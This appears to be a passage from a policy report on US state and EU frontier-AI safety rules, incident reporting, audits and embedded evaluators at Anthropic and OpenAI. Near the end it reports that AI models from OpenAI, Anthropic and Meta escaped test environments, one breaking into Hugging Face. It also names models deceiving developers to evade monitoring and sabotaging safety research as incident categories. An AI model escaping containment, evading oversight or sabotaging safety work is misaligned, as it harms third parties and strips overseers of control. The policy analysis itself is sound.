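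Law firms disagree about whether these laws form a single standard. Levi and colleagues call them a "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate the same models nationwide. The laws have nearly identical definitions and topics, which favours the second description. If it is right, a topic missing from all three laws could be missing from the national legal baseline.

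### The European Code and its enforcement dates

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about wording. Under its safety chapter, as quoted by METR, signatories must define risk tiers that are "measurable" and expressed in terms of a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, so the company has to describe a more dangerous model in advance. Signatories also commit to continue with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. None of the three American laws lists a condition for halting among its required topics.

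The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

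### Why strict enforcement can reward vague promises

The American laws hold developers to safety plans that they write themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. A company can be fined for skipping a specific test only if it promised to run it.

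In the worked example, breaking the loosely worded promise of internal safeguards saved $25 million and carried an expected loss of $14.4 million. If stricter enforcement doubled the possible loss, the expected loss would rise to $28.8 million and the developer would have reason to keep the promise. But the developer could instead make the wording even vaguer. If that cut s from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected loss would fall to $9.6 million, and the developer could again profit by skipping the safeguards.

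Stricter enforcement therefore works well when the text is fixed, but less well when the company can revise it. The company could also shorten its legal framework and move its more ambitious promises to a separate voluntary document. OpenAI's use of two documents fits this incentive, although the split may also have protected the more ambitious document.

SB 53 makes this kind of retreat more visible by requiring developers to publish and justify every material change, but it doesn't forbid them from weakening their promises. It is too early to tell how much the law has affected the wording of frameworks, especially since competition was already pushing developers to loosen them before the law took effect.

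### Limiting how little a framework can promise

The simplest remedy is to require certain topics, as all three states do. A large developer covered by these laws couldn't publish a framework that left out capability thresholds, as Cohere's and Naver's do. But the ten required topics mostly cover what leading developers already did. They don't include conditions for halting development or deployment, or full capability elicitation, which would burden developers most and were among the elements most often missing from the twelve voluntary frameworks.

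Requiring developers to cover a topic also reveals little if one vague paragraph is enough to comply. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to give "specific detail" on several topics, say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, and publish their reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The final law contains none of these requirements.

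Regulators could instead set minimums that a company can't avoid through the wording of its own framework, such as a list of required tests or a level of security for the most dangerous models. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a separate bill that would create a state AI standards commission. The state would publish minimum requirements and stricter advanced standards to recognise better practice.

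The right minimum is hard to choose because AI tests can become outdated within months, and a company might do exactly what the regulator required and nothing more. GOSIP is an example of this risk, since the American government kept that mandate until after a rival standard had won. A regulator could reduce the risk by reviewing its tests often. It could also start with requirements that don't depend on new science, such as deadlines and named decision-makers.

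Besides checking whether a company kept its promises, auditors could judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose a framework promises only "appropriate" security and the company has very little. An auditor checking compliance might accept the company's own view of what is appropriate, but one judging adequacy could say that the security wouldn't stop an ordinary criminal. Vague wording would then help the company much less.

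Illinois's audit requirement could help a little to expose omissions. Auditors must assess a company's internal controls in detail, but their main task is to decide whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. This may not be enough, because certifying management systems in the chemical industry had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents.

Judging adequacy requires more expertise, and two competent auditors may disagree about a risk that nobody has seen. There may also be too few qualified auditors. In 2025, California legislators proposed annual audits starting in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law did not require audits.

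### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have allowed outside assessments without a law requiring them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

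Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as "employee-like access" and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

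OpenAI announced a similar programme in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own agreed scope.

| Arrangement | What outsiders may see | Who publishes | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | METR | Non-public information |
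| Four assessors at OpenAI | Material within each assessor's agreed scope | The assessors | Confidential information, and it may ask for delays |
| Illinois auditors from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | Trade secrets and sensitive security information |

METR published a first result from its work inside Anthropic three weeks after the announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

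That is a plausible reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make AI more dangerous. But readers had to take much of the assessment on trust. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

The access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was greatly speeding up its research, but not doubling its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public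 statement wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, and readers could easily have concluded that the figure was well below two.

Embedded evaluators can therefore raise q a great deal, at least for the evaluators themselves. So far they have mainly assessed how dangerous a company's models are, not whether the company keeps each promise in its framework. The access is also voluntary, so a company that wants to hide an omission can refuse it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

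### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's request

SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, and the rules did not cover those either.

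The statute's definition of a critical safety incident largely explains why. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but such a risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

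The July 2025 version of the bill was broader. It included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", so it might have covered the break-in if Hugging Face had suffered a financial loss.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and supported it only after the governor signed it. The legislative session had only days left, so it was unclear whether legislators could act in time.

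Critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that the new protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made much the same argument about costs in 2025, when it warned California's governor that start-ups often couldn't afford to comply.

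The moat argument depends on who would have to do the monitoring. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a new duty with the same threshold would exempt most start-ups. But SB 53 already requires smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents, so legislators could extend the monitoring duty to them.

Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, suggesting that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that companies couldn't condemn an irresponsible race while fighting sensible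 rules.

OpenAI's request does not easily fit the pattern of a vendor that gains by leaving things out, even if OpenAI acted out of self-interest. It was already paying for extra monitoring after the break-in, and a law would make its rivals pay too. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that companies behind the leaders were in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily".

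The request was also narrow. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches the attack on Hugging Face but would not cover a model that sabotaged safety research inside OpenAI.
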